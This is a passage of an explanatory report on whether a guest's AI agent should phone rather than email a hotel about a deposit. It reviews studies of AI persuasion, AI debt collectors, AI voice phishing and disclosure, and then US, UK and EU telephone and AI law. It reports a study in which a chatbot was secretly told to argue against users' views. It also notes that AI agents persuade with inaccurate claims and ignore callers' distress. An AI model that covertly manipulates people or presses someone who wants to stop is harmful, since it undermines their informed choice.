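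The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
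|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

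The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donating money is closer to granting a refund than changing an opinion is, although the sum was tiny and the donors were spending their own money.

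Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all groups that number closely predicted persuasion. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

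A telephone call removes much of this advantage, because the AI could no longer deliver five times as many words as a human. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, one of the AI's replies would take two minutes to read aloud, and few clerks would listen to the end. The experiment does not show that an AI and a human would be equally persuasive by telephone, though, because the AI would still never need to stop and think, and people speak much faster than the slowed-down AI wrote.

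### Conversation and exposure

Switching from email to a call also adds a back-and-forth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, found that a written conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, depending on the model. So if a call were 50% more persuasive than an email, the back-and-forth alone could explain the difference. If a hotel answered its email, the agent could have the same exchange in writing.

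Getting the conversation started may matter more than whether the AI writes or speaks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

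Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that amounts to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and about 21 points for the open conversation.

The open conversation contained much more argument than the covert ones, so the comparison doesn't show that people find openness itself persuasive. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. When it did, the sentences naming the policy had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants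 gave their opinions straight afterwards and persuasion by AI fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

For the traveller, an email in a spam folder can't persuade anyone, just as a persuasive chatbot can't change minds on a subject that never comes up. A call can get the message heard, even if the agent's voice makes it no more persuasive.

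### The same words in text and in speech

The best test of whether an AI is more persuasive by voice or in writing would give some people its message in writing and others the same message in speech. Such trials are hard to find, and the closest ones don't settle the question.

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls by AI and human voices. Their main results are about the scams and the voices, not the difference between hearing and reading a call. Of all participants, 16.5% said they would comply. In the most effective category, a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might. These are survey answers, and people might act differently on a real call.

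*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI changed people's minds more than a neutral conversation did, in both text and audio. But only 32 people took part in the standard text version and 24 in the audio version, too few to detect a modest difference between text and audio. The audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, which a clerk on the telephone would not have.

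In an older test, from 2024, OpenAI compared AI voices with human ones by measuring how far each could shift the political opinions of more than 3,800 Americans. Recorded clips of its GPT-4o voice model had 78% of the effect of human clips, and live conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans, according to results quoted by Willison (2024) in *8th August 2024*. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* concluded that the voice feature did not meaningfully increase the risks the company tracks. A version of GPT-4o was also among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with humans in writing, where the AI side was clearly more persuasive. The two tests used different tasks and different human persuaders, but they suggest that a model's written results may not predict how persuasive it is by voice.

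### AI debt collectors

Debt collection is the closest test of whether an AI can apply pressure by telephone, because borrowers often don't want to pay. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers. The AI followed a script, sorted borrowers' answers into seven types and spoke in a voice easily recognised as synthetic. Like the human callers, it explained the debt, warned of the consequences of not paying and tried to get a promise to pay.

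Under the lender's rules, debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay normally stayed with AI callers permanently, while debts just above that line went to humans by the sixth day at the latest. Borrowers on either side of the line were otherwise alike, so the researchers could compare them. For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised trial among people who had fallen behind for the second time. Humans called half of them throughout, while AI called the other half from the second day to the fifth before humans took over.

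The table below shows how far AI callers fell behind, in percentage points of the amount originally overdue, with late payments discounted.

| Days overdue | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI until day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised trial, the gap reached 12 points on day 5 and shrank to 2 by day 10, after humans had taken over, but it never quite closed. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

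Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak first call could cause the lasting damage. First calls made at weekends or by inexperienced staff also brought in less money, but those losses mostly disappeared within days. This suggests that people react badly to an AI in particular. The researchers do not draw that conclusion because even their weakest human callers did far better than the AI, and an equally bad human caller might have done as much harm.

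#### Why the AI collected less

Human callers phoned borrowers more often than the AI did, and at later stages they were more likely to call a borrower's parents or colleagues, a tactic that Chinese regulators restrict. Neither difference explains most of the early gap. On the first day of calls, when almost no callers contacted relatives, the AI was 8.8 points behind, and the researchers attribute only 1.7 points of that to the longer intervals between its calls.

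The researchers then compared the first call that each borrower answered. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds as on a human, but conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

Promises to the AI also seemed to have less effect on whether borrowers paid. Borrowers who promised a human they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who spoke to a human and promised nothing. With the AI, the difference was 13 percentage points. Borrowers who made promises may have meant to pay anyway, so this comparison is only suggestive. It does fit other research in which people found it less unpleasant to behave badly in front of a machine.

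If hotel clerks respond the same way, a clerk who tells the agent "I'll look into it" may feel little obligation to do so, and the hotel may be less helpful the next time the traveller needs something.

The AI came closer to matching humans where a reminder was probably enough. On small debts, its shortfall against humans shrank to about 2% in the long run with the most creditworthy borrowers, but stayed larger with the least creditworthy, who probably needed more persuading. The pattern is not consistent, since in the randomised trial early AI calls put off the most creditworthy borrowers for longest. Still, it gives some support for having an agent ring only to ask whether the emails arrived.

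The calls date from 2021 and 2022, and the system improved during that period. An upgrade in autumn 2021 raised collections over the first five days by 3 points. But a more recent sales caller built on a large language model had a similar weakness. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) found the AI competitive with human staff in the routine parts of a call but worse at complex persuasion.

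### Telling people that the caller is an AI

The borrowers in China could hear that they were talking to a machine. With a more natural voice, people may know only if the caller tells them. *Machines versus Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment on this kind of disclosure, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who heard the disclosure also rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same system.

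A later experiment found that disclosure reduced responses much less. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports on work with a Chinese freight platform whose chatbot telephoned 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by around 11%. If an undisclosed chatbot got a yes from 100 people, a disclosed one would get about 20 by Luo and colleagues' figure and 89 by the freight figure.

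The offers may explain part of that difference. The customers in the 2019 study were deciding whether to take out a loan, while drivers on a freight platform are looking for work and have a reason to listen no matter who is calling. A guest's refund request is more like the loan offer, because the hotel gains nothing by hearing it.

Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot filler words and interjections, which had drawn criticism when Google demonstrated Duplex. These additions lengthened conversations by 24.9% and raised drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1%. They also helped when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a chatbot. A developer can therefore obey a disclosure rule and regain some of the persuasiveness lost by disclosing if it makes the agent sound human. The filler words don't deceive anyone who has understood the disclosure, but an agent that uses them only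 because they raise its success rate fits Klenk's description of manipulation as negligence.

In writing, disclosure seems to matter much less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling a message as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the labels. One possible reason is that an argument reads the same whoever wrote it, while people stay on a call partly out of courtesy, which they may feel they owe less to a machine.

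Disclosure therefore probably reduces the chances of success for the traveller's agent more by telephone than by email. This gives developers a motive to hide or blur it on the telephone, where a clerk is most likely to be misled. A softer remedy is to explain why an AI is calling. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which a caller built on a large language model arranges appointments with 8,000 customers. Half of them hear an extra sentence about the benefit to them, such as an earlier appointment. The registry lists no results.

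### Newer voices

The voices in most of these field experiments are out of date. In the scam study, participants rated some AI voices about as persuasive as human ones, and one system, Sesame, sometimes scored slightly higher. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post about the same study, frequent AI users were no better at identifying the artificial voices than people who had never used AI.

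People have also become more suspicious of real voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 listeners to tell genuine recordings from fakes. Listeners recognised genuine speech 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in 2021, but spotted fakes about as well as before. If AI calls become common, a traveller who rings the hotel herself may have to convince the clerk that she is a person.

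A developer can also choose the voice. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls and found that no single voice worked best. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one, and plain statements worked better than questions. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and whether the call came on a weekday. An agent could pick a different voice for each person it calls.

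A human canvasser who hears irritation can apologise and end the call, but a voice agent that sounds human may not respond to it. Research quoted in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* found that current voice systems often act on a speaker's words and ignore the tone. Three of the four systems tested could reliably identify distress, fear or sarcasm when asked, but disregarded it when making decisions. Such an agent may persuade less well than a human, and may also keep talking to a clerk who clearly sounds as if she wants to stop.

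An AI caller in late 2026 could well do better than the debt collectors of 2021, since it can hold an open-ended conversation in a voice that many people take for human. How much better is unknown. The written experiments can't be used to estimate it, because the AI's advantage in them depended on long, instant replies to people who had agreed to spend 15 minutes reading them. In a useful trial, one current model would make the same request by email and by phone to businesses that had not replied, and would disclose at the start that it was an AI. The trial would record refunds, refusals and later goodwill.

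## How the law treats a call differently from an email

Different laws apply when an AI agent switches from email to phone calls. In the United States, a business may send marketing email until the recipient objects, but it needs consent before it uses an artificial voice to call a mobile phone. Legislators wrote most of these rules for businesses that contact consumers, so they often don't cover an agent acting for a hotel guest. The rule on calls to mobile phones is an important exception and can still apply to such an agent.

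### Which contacts need consent

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs commercial email in the United States. Senders don't need permission, but they must use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address, and let recipients opt out and honor that choice within ten business days. The Act covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something. The traveller's emails only ask for her $180 back, so these requirements don't apply to them.

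Calls come under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Except in an emergency, a caller needs "prior express consent" to use an artificial or prerecorded voice on any of these lines:

- a mobile number
- a line on which the person called pays for the call
- an emergency line, or a patient's room in a hospital or similar place
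- a residential line, with some exemptions

An ordinary business landline is not on the list of protected lines, so an agent with an artificial voice can usually call a hotel's front desk without prior consent. But many hotels publish a toll-free number, where the hotel pays for the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes and enforces the detailed rules, counts toll-free lines as protected in its *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. The agent would therefore need the hotel's consent to call that number, even though it is meant for guests.

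A small guesthouse's phone number may be the owner's home line. The FCC's rules (*Delivery restrictions*, Code of Federal Regulations) allow a caller to make up to three artificial-voice calls to a residential line in any 30-day period without consent, if the calls contain no advertising and the caller honours opt-outs.

The statute's rule on mobiles covers calls using "any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice", so an artificial voice is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) suggests, in a passage about scams with cloned voices, that a call needs an autodialer to count as a robocall, but the statute doesn't require one. An autodialer generates numbers at random or in sequence, while the traveller's agent dials one number that it found online, so the rule covers its call only because of the voice. If the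 agent texts that number instead, it uses no voice, and the consent rule doesn't seem to apply.

If a call breaks the rule, the owner could sue for $500 per call, or for his actual loss if that is greater, and a court can triple the award if the violation was deliberate. Suppose a call to his mobile would raise the chance of a refund by 30 percentage points, which is worth $54 to the traveller. If the chance that he sues and wins $500 is above about 11%, the call costs her more than it gains on average. Private lawsuits matter more because the government rarely collects its fines. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the FCC nor the Department of Justice collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023.

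Emergency calls are exempt from the consent requirement, and the FCC defines an emergency as a situation affecting consumers' health and safety. An agent trying to arrange delivery of insulin that a patient needs tonight could therefore probably call the pharmacist's mobile without consent.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

In early 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC released a unanimous ruling that the TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices cover AI-generated human voices.

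*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, notes that AI-voice calls remain legal but face the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, although some headlines reported a ban. Sales calls to mobiles and residential lines need written consent. A call about a refund isn't a sales call, so spoken consent is enough.

Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the ruling still applies if a human controls the voice. A Grok Bot user who types replies for the bot to speak and a deaf traveller who types every word herself and has software read it aloud are therefore both making artificial-voice calls. Unlike a hearing guest who speaks on the phone, the deaf traveller needs the owner's consent to call his mobile.

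The consent rule doesn't apply if a human speaks on the call and nobody uses an autodialer. If Meta had gone ahead with its plan to have human contractors make Muse's calls, a contractor could have dialed the owner's mobile by hand without asking first. The call would have interrupted the owner as much as one from an AI, and the owner might have found it harder to say no to a person.

### Do courts still have to follow the FCC?

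For years, many federal courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* reports that the Court held, 6–3, that district courts in civil enforcement cases may reject an agency's reading of a statute. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Empowers Federal Judges to Reinterpret TCPA Rules* quotes the majority as writing that "District courts are not bound by the agency's interpretation". Judges must still give that interpretation appropriate respect.

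The 2024 ruling on AI voices is an interpretation of this kind, so a court could reject it. That seems unlikely for calls to mobiles, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. A defendant might argue that Congress meant machines that play a message, not software that listens and answers. This argument is stronger for residential lines, because the statute covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message" on those lines, and the rule on mobiles doesn't contain those words.

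It is harder to predict what a court would accept as consent. The owner put his mobile number online, and the FCC said in a 1992 order that people who knowingly give out their numbers have in effect agreed to be called on them, unless they say otherwise. The traveller could rely on that order, but a judge no longer has to follow it. The owner could answer that he published the number for suppliers and never agreed to hear from a guest's software. Google faces a similar question with Gemini, which calls businesses unless they opt out. If a plumber's listed number is a mobile, Google needs the plumber's consent, and it is debatable whether the listing counts as consent.

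The law firm Troutman (2025) reported that within weeks of the decision, two district courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day. Cooley's *McLaughlin Chiropractic US Supreme Court Invites New Era of TCPA Jurisprudence* (2025) advised companies that offer AI calling services to review their practices, since the FCC's interpretations are now less reliable guidance. The decision probably matters less for rules that Congress expressly told the FCC to write, such as the one on identifying the caller.

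### The proposal to make AI callers disclose themselves

Every artificial-voice message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and must also give a telephone number. This applies on any line, so the traveller's agent has to do both even when it calls the front desk. But it can comply by giving her name and number without saying that it is an AI.

On 7 August 2024, the FCC adopted a proposal to change that, which it released the next day (Federal Register, 2024). Callers would have to disclose during a call that they were using an AI-generated voice, and tell people about such calls when asking for their consent. The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call", quoted in the National Law Review, covers only outbound calls. A guest's AI agent would therefore have to disclose itself when calling a hotel, but an AI answering the hotel's telephone would not.

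The proposal also included an exemption to help people with speech or hearing disabilities use AI on the telephone, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts* (2024). The exemption might have helped the deaf traveller who types her side of the call.

Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the FCC's proposal, while political consultants opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. AARP argued that people who know they are talking to an AI will be more alert to fraud. The privacy group EPIC and other advocates wanted a stricter rule for interactive AI calls, requiring both disclosure and explicit consent. These groups accepted that many AI-voice calls are harmless, such as medical appointment reminders. Treating interactive calls more strictly fits the evidence on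 persuasion better than a single rule for all AI voices, because a caller that can answer objections has more ways to press someone than a recording does.

As of 20 July 2026, the FCC's rules did not include the definition or the duty to disclose. The QUIET Act, a bill in Congress, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, but as of May 2026 no committee had held a hearing on robocalls in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027.

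The FCC has since moved towards looser rules. On 28 October 2025, its commissioners unanimously approved proposals to simplify or remove several TCPA rules (Hutnik and Wainwright, *Look Who's Calling*, 2025). One would change the requirement to give a telephone number in prerecorded calls. Another would remove the automated opt-out from artificial-voice sales calls. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected to this and noted that the opt-out also protects small-business owners' mobiles. The FCC's draft 2026 order on opt-outs, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, would let callers interpret some requests to stop more narrowly.

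### The petition on political calls

On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobiles without the recipient's consent. The request covers AI voices but only noncommercial calls, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Callers would have to respect call limits and opt-outs. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

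The group's president, David McIntosh, argues that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a delivery update, which the FCC already exempts. His group also expects the change to help campaigns reach voters in more languages and to make polls more accurate. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicts "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports both positions. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) also warns of deepfakes that mimic voices people recognise.

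McIntosh's comparison leaves out why the existing exemptions are tolerable. A delivery company may normally send one notice per package, to the person expecting it. A bank may send up to three messages over three days about a suspected fraud, and only to a number its customer provided. A doctor's office may send one message a day, and at most three a week. None of these messages may contain advertising or count against the recipient's phone plan. The recipients already have dealings with the caller and probably want the information, but most voters have no such relationship with the campaigns that would call them.

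The petition wouldn't help the traveller, whose call isn't political. But it shows that anyone who wants to use AI voices in calls to mobile phones, including the makers of calling agents, can ask the FCC for an exemption.

### Limits on hours and repeated calls

Some telephone rules address pressure directly. Telemarketers may not call residential subscribers before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the subscriber's local time. They also may not call residential numbers on the national Do Not Call registry unless they have permission or an existing business relationship. If a residential subscriber asks a company to stop its sales calls, the company must comply within ten business days and keep the request on file for five years.

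These rules don't protect the hotel's front desk from the traveller's AI agent, even if it calls at three in the morning. The TCPA defines a "telephone solicitation" as a call made to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest, which doesn't cover a refund request. The hotel also isn't a residential subscriber.

Regulation F, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in force since November 2021, limits how often debt collectors can telephone people. A collector is presumed to break the law if it calls someone more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about that debt. The collector can rebut this presumption. A consumer can also argue that calls within these limits broke the law, since four calls in an hour, for example, might be harassment.

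The rule is much stricter after a conversation. A collector who speaks to someone on Monday should normally wait until the following Monday to call again. Survey researchers arrived at a similar interval because they found that second approaches work better after a week.

Regulation F sets no equivalent number for emails or texts, although the general ban on harassment covers them. The regulation applies only to firms that collect consumers' debts, mostly on behalf of other companies. The traveller is an individual collecting her own money from a business, so her agent may call the hotel an eighth time without triggering the presumption.

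### Britain and the European Union

The law in Britain and the EU distinguishes less between a marketing email and an automated call. Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) implement the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, and Britain has kept them since leaving the EU. The table compares the main rules for businesses that send marketing.

| | Email | Live call from a human | Automated or artificial-voice call |
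|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed until the recipient opts out | Allowed unless the number is on the Do Not Call registry or the person has told the company to stop | Written consent for mobiles and residential lines |
| Britain | Consent from individuals, with an exception for existing customers; not needed from companies | Usually allowed unless the person or company has objected or joined a preference register | Consent, from companies too |
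| European Union | Consent from individuals, with an exception for existing customers | Each country chooses between prior consent and opt-out | Consent from individuals; each country decides how to protect companies |

An American business can email someone without first getting consent, but it needs consent before calling them with an artificial voice. In Britain and the EU, a business generally needs an individual's consent for both. Britain's PECR also requires consent for automated marketing calls to businesses, a protection American companies lack on their landlines.

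A conversational agent may not fall into the last column. PECR defines an automated calling system partly by its ability to call a series of numbers and transmit sounds that are "not live speech". A recorded message fits that description. A synthetic voice that answers questions is probably not live speech either, but the definition dates from 2003. The question doesn't affect the traveller, because a refund request is not marketing and needs no consent under any of these rules.

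The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes unusually close to the same-rules principle. It bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations", whether by telephone, fax, email or other remote media, except where national law allows such contact to enforce a contractual obligation. The traveller's claim for her deposit might well qualify for that exception, but she doesn't need it, because the directive covers only what traders do to consumers.

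Two provisions of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, apply whether or not the person affected is a consumer. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. An announced call about $180 wouldn't meet those conditions, even if the clerk found it awkward to refuse. The ban also mostly doesn't cover nagging, which troubled the philosophers.

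The second provision matters more here. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The only general exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty protects hotel clerks as well as shoppers, and it covers both emails and calls. Because it falls on the provider, it applies even though the traveller is a private individual. Grok Bot's phrase "virtual assistant" is ambiguous, so relying on it to comply would be risky.

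### One message in three places

Suppose the agent writes one message: "I'm contacting you for a guest whose $180 deposit hasn't come back. Did you receive her two emails?" It could email this to the hotel, say it to whoever answers the front-desk landline, or say it to the owner on his mobile. If the hotel is American, the following federal rules apply.

| | Email to the hotel | AI voice to the front-desk landline | AI voice to the owner's mobile |
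|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent need consent first? | No | No, unless the line is toll-free | Yes |
| Must it identify who is responsible for the message? | Not under CAN-SPAM | Yes, at the start | Yes, at the start |
| Must it disclose that it is an AI? | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule |
| Do the sales-call hours apply? | No | No | No |
| What can the recipient claim if there was no consent? | Nothing | Nothing | $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if deliberate |

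State law may add to this, since the TCPA lets states impose stricter rules on artificial-voice calls within their borders.

The message contains no advertising or deception and is worded the same each time, so whether the agent may deliver it depends only on the line and the voice it uses. In the silence variant, the agent may email again or call the desk, but it may not call the mobile unless the owner has agreed to be called. A refusal to refund the deposit does not change the table, because these rules concern contact and not the merits of a claim. A request from the hotel to stop would withdraw any consent the owner had given.

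The legal results partly match the ethical ones. Under the TCPA, calling the owner's private number is much riskier than calling the front desk, but this is because the number is a mobile, not because it is private. The agent also needs consent to call a guesthouse's only published number if that number is a mobile. An agent could text the owner's private number late at night without breaking the consent rule.

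### Why a guest's agent escapes most of the rules

Nearly all of these protections assume that a business is contacting a consumer. The hours and registry rules protect residential subscribers from sellers, Regulation F protects debtors from collectors, and the EU directive protects consumers from traders. When a guest's agent calls a hotel, the consumer is calling and the business has to answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that American businesses are protected mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones.

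There were good reasons for this. Businesses advertise their numbers, employ people to answer calls and usually have more power than a single customer. Congress also had little need to limit guests' calls, because guests had limited time to make them, though agents remove that limit.

In 1991 Congress told the FCC to consider rules that would let businesses avoid artificial-voice calls they hadn't agreed to, but the FCC's rules in July 2026 still didn't require consent for such calls to ordinary business landlines. The TCPA also forbids callers to use an autodialer to tie up two or more lines of the same business at once. Because the ban covers only autodialers, several guests' agents that each look up a hotel's number and dial it once do not break it, even if together they tie up the hotel's lines.

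Harassment laws cover some of what remains. They apply to private individuals as well as companies, and repeated calls meant to harass a clerk can be illegal even if each call alone would have been lawful. But these laws often depend on the caller's intent. A guest whose agent called 20 times while she slept may not have meant to harass anyone, and the agent's intentions are, at best, hard to establish in court.

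Extending the consent rule to business landlines would protect clerks, but it would also let hotels block every call by withholding consent. People who cannot easily use a telephone would lose the most. Disclosure and a limit on frequency would do less damage to honest claims, and would address who is calling and how often, neither of which a clerk can control.

The TCPA already contains a model for such a rule. When the FCC exempts calls to residential lines or mobiles from the consent requirement, it has to specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times. An equivalent rule for agents might let them call only on behalf of a named customer, only on numbers that a business publishes for customers, and no more than twice a month about the same request.

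## Does a request to stop in one channel apply to the others?

If the hotel emails "do not contact us again", the traveller's agent can still ring an ordinary front-desk landline without breaking American telephone law, because the call doesn't require the hotel's consent. Whether the agent should ring depends on whether the hotel's refusal covers phone calls as well as email. The FCC has spent almost three years on a version of that question, in a dispute over a rule lawyers call "revoke-all".

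### A rule that never took effect

The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls*, adopted in February 2024, let people opt out of robotexts and robocalls by any reasonable means, including an email or a voicemail. Robocalls include any call in an artificial voice. In line with the same-rules principle, it also confirmed that someone who texts "stop" has opted out of robocalls too, because consent is specific to the person called and not to the method used to withdraw it.

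The FCC then extended the opt-out across topics. A customer who replied "stop" to a payment reminder from her bank would also have ended its fraud alerts, login codes and any other automated message that needed her consent. The bank could text her once to ask what she meant, without trying to change her mind, and had to treat silence as a request to stop everything.

Banks said they could not meet this requirement in time. Large banks have many business units with separate calling systems, often run by outside firms, and a "stop" sent to one unit would have had to reach them all. On 7 April 2025, four days before the rule was due to take effect, the FCC delayed by a year the part that extended a "stop" to unrelated topics. In January 2026 it delayed that part again, to 31 January 2027. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FCC Delays TCPA Consent Revocation Rule Again* noted that telemarketers could meanwhile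 keep applying an opt-out to a single brand or type of call. Most of the other 2024 changes took effect in April 2025, according to National Law Review's *Portion of TCPA Global Revocation Rules Further Extended* (2026).

In July 2025 two lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) raised concerns with the FCC about the banks' proposals (Saunders and Crotty, 2025, *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation*). But by September, NCLC had joined the American Bankers Association in asking the FCC to reconsider the rule. In June 2026 the two groups and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, proposed a compromise that would let a company read an opt-out narrowly if it told people it was doing so and gave them a way to stop everything (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

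### The 2026 order

The FCC adopted only part of that compromise. Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, reports that it approved a new order by three votes to none on 30 September 2026. The order took effect on 25 November, so revoke-all never applied across topics. According to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order makes three main changes to opt-outs:

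- A company may treat an opt-out from an informational message, meaning one without advertising or telemarketing, as covering only that category of message.
- An opt-out from a marketing message ends all marketing robocalls and robotexts from that company.
- A company may name an exclusive way to opt out. It can choose an automated voice or keypad option, a reply text with a listed word such as "stop", or a website or telephone number. If it states the method clearly in the call or text, it can ignore requests that people make in any other way.

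The order narrowed opt-outs by topic but not by channel. Each category still includes both robocalls and texts, so a customer who texts "stop" to a payment reminder should not then get the same reminder by robocall.

The channel does matter to how people opt out. If a company has named its website as the only place to do so, someone who tells its AI caller "stop calling me" may not have opted out. In 2024 the FCC banned companies from requiring a single opt-out method because this could significantly hinder people. In its September 2026 draft of the new order, the FCC instead accepted the complaint that processing unusually worded requests by hand was slow and expensive. This complaint is less convincing when the caller is a conversational AI agent, which can understand "please leave me alone" about as easily as a listed keyword.

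### Fraud alerts and repeated refusals

Supporters of narrow opt-outs point to the messages that customers would otherwise lose by accident. Someone who is tired of payment reminders probably still wants to know if a thief has used her card. The draft order cites a survey, submitted by the bankers' association, in which 62% of respondents worried that revoke-all would cut them off from messages such as fraud alerts. The association had an interest in that result, but consumer groups shared the concern, and NCLC (2026) asked for rules that would make it harder to lose fraud alerts by accident. Electricity companies added that the law requires them to send some notices.

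The drawback of a narrow reading is that people may have to refuse repeatedly. The FCC conceded that some would need to opt out more than once, but it called the burden minimal. That may be optimistic, because the draft sets no minimum breadth for a category, so a company that divided its messages into ten categories could require ten opt-outs.

Suppose 1,000 customers text "stop" to a payment reminder. Of these, 800 want to keep their fraud alerts and 200 want no more messages at all. The revoke-all rule cuts off the 800 from alerts they want, and the new order makes the 200 refuse again. If the bank's confirmation text said "reply STOP ALL to end every message", both groups could get what they wanted with at most one extra reply.

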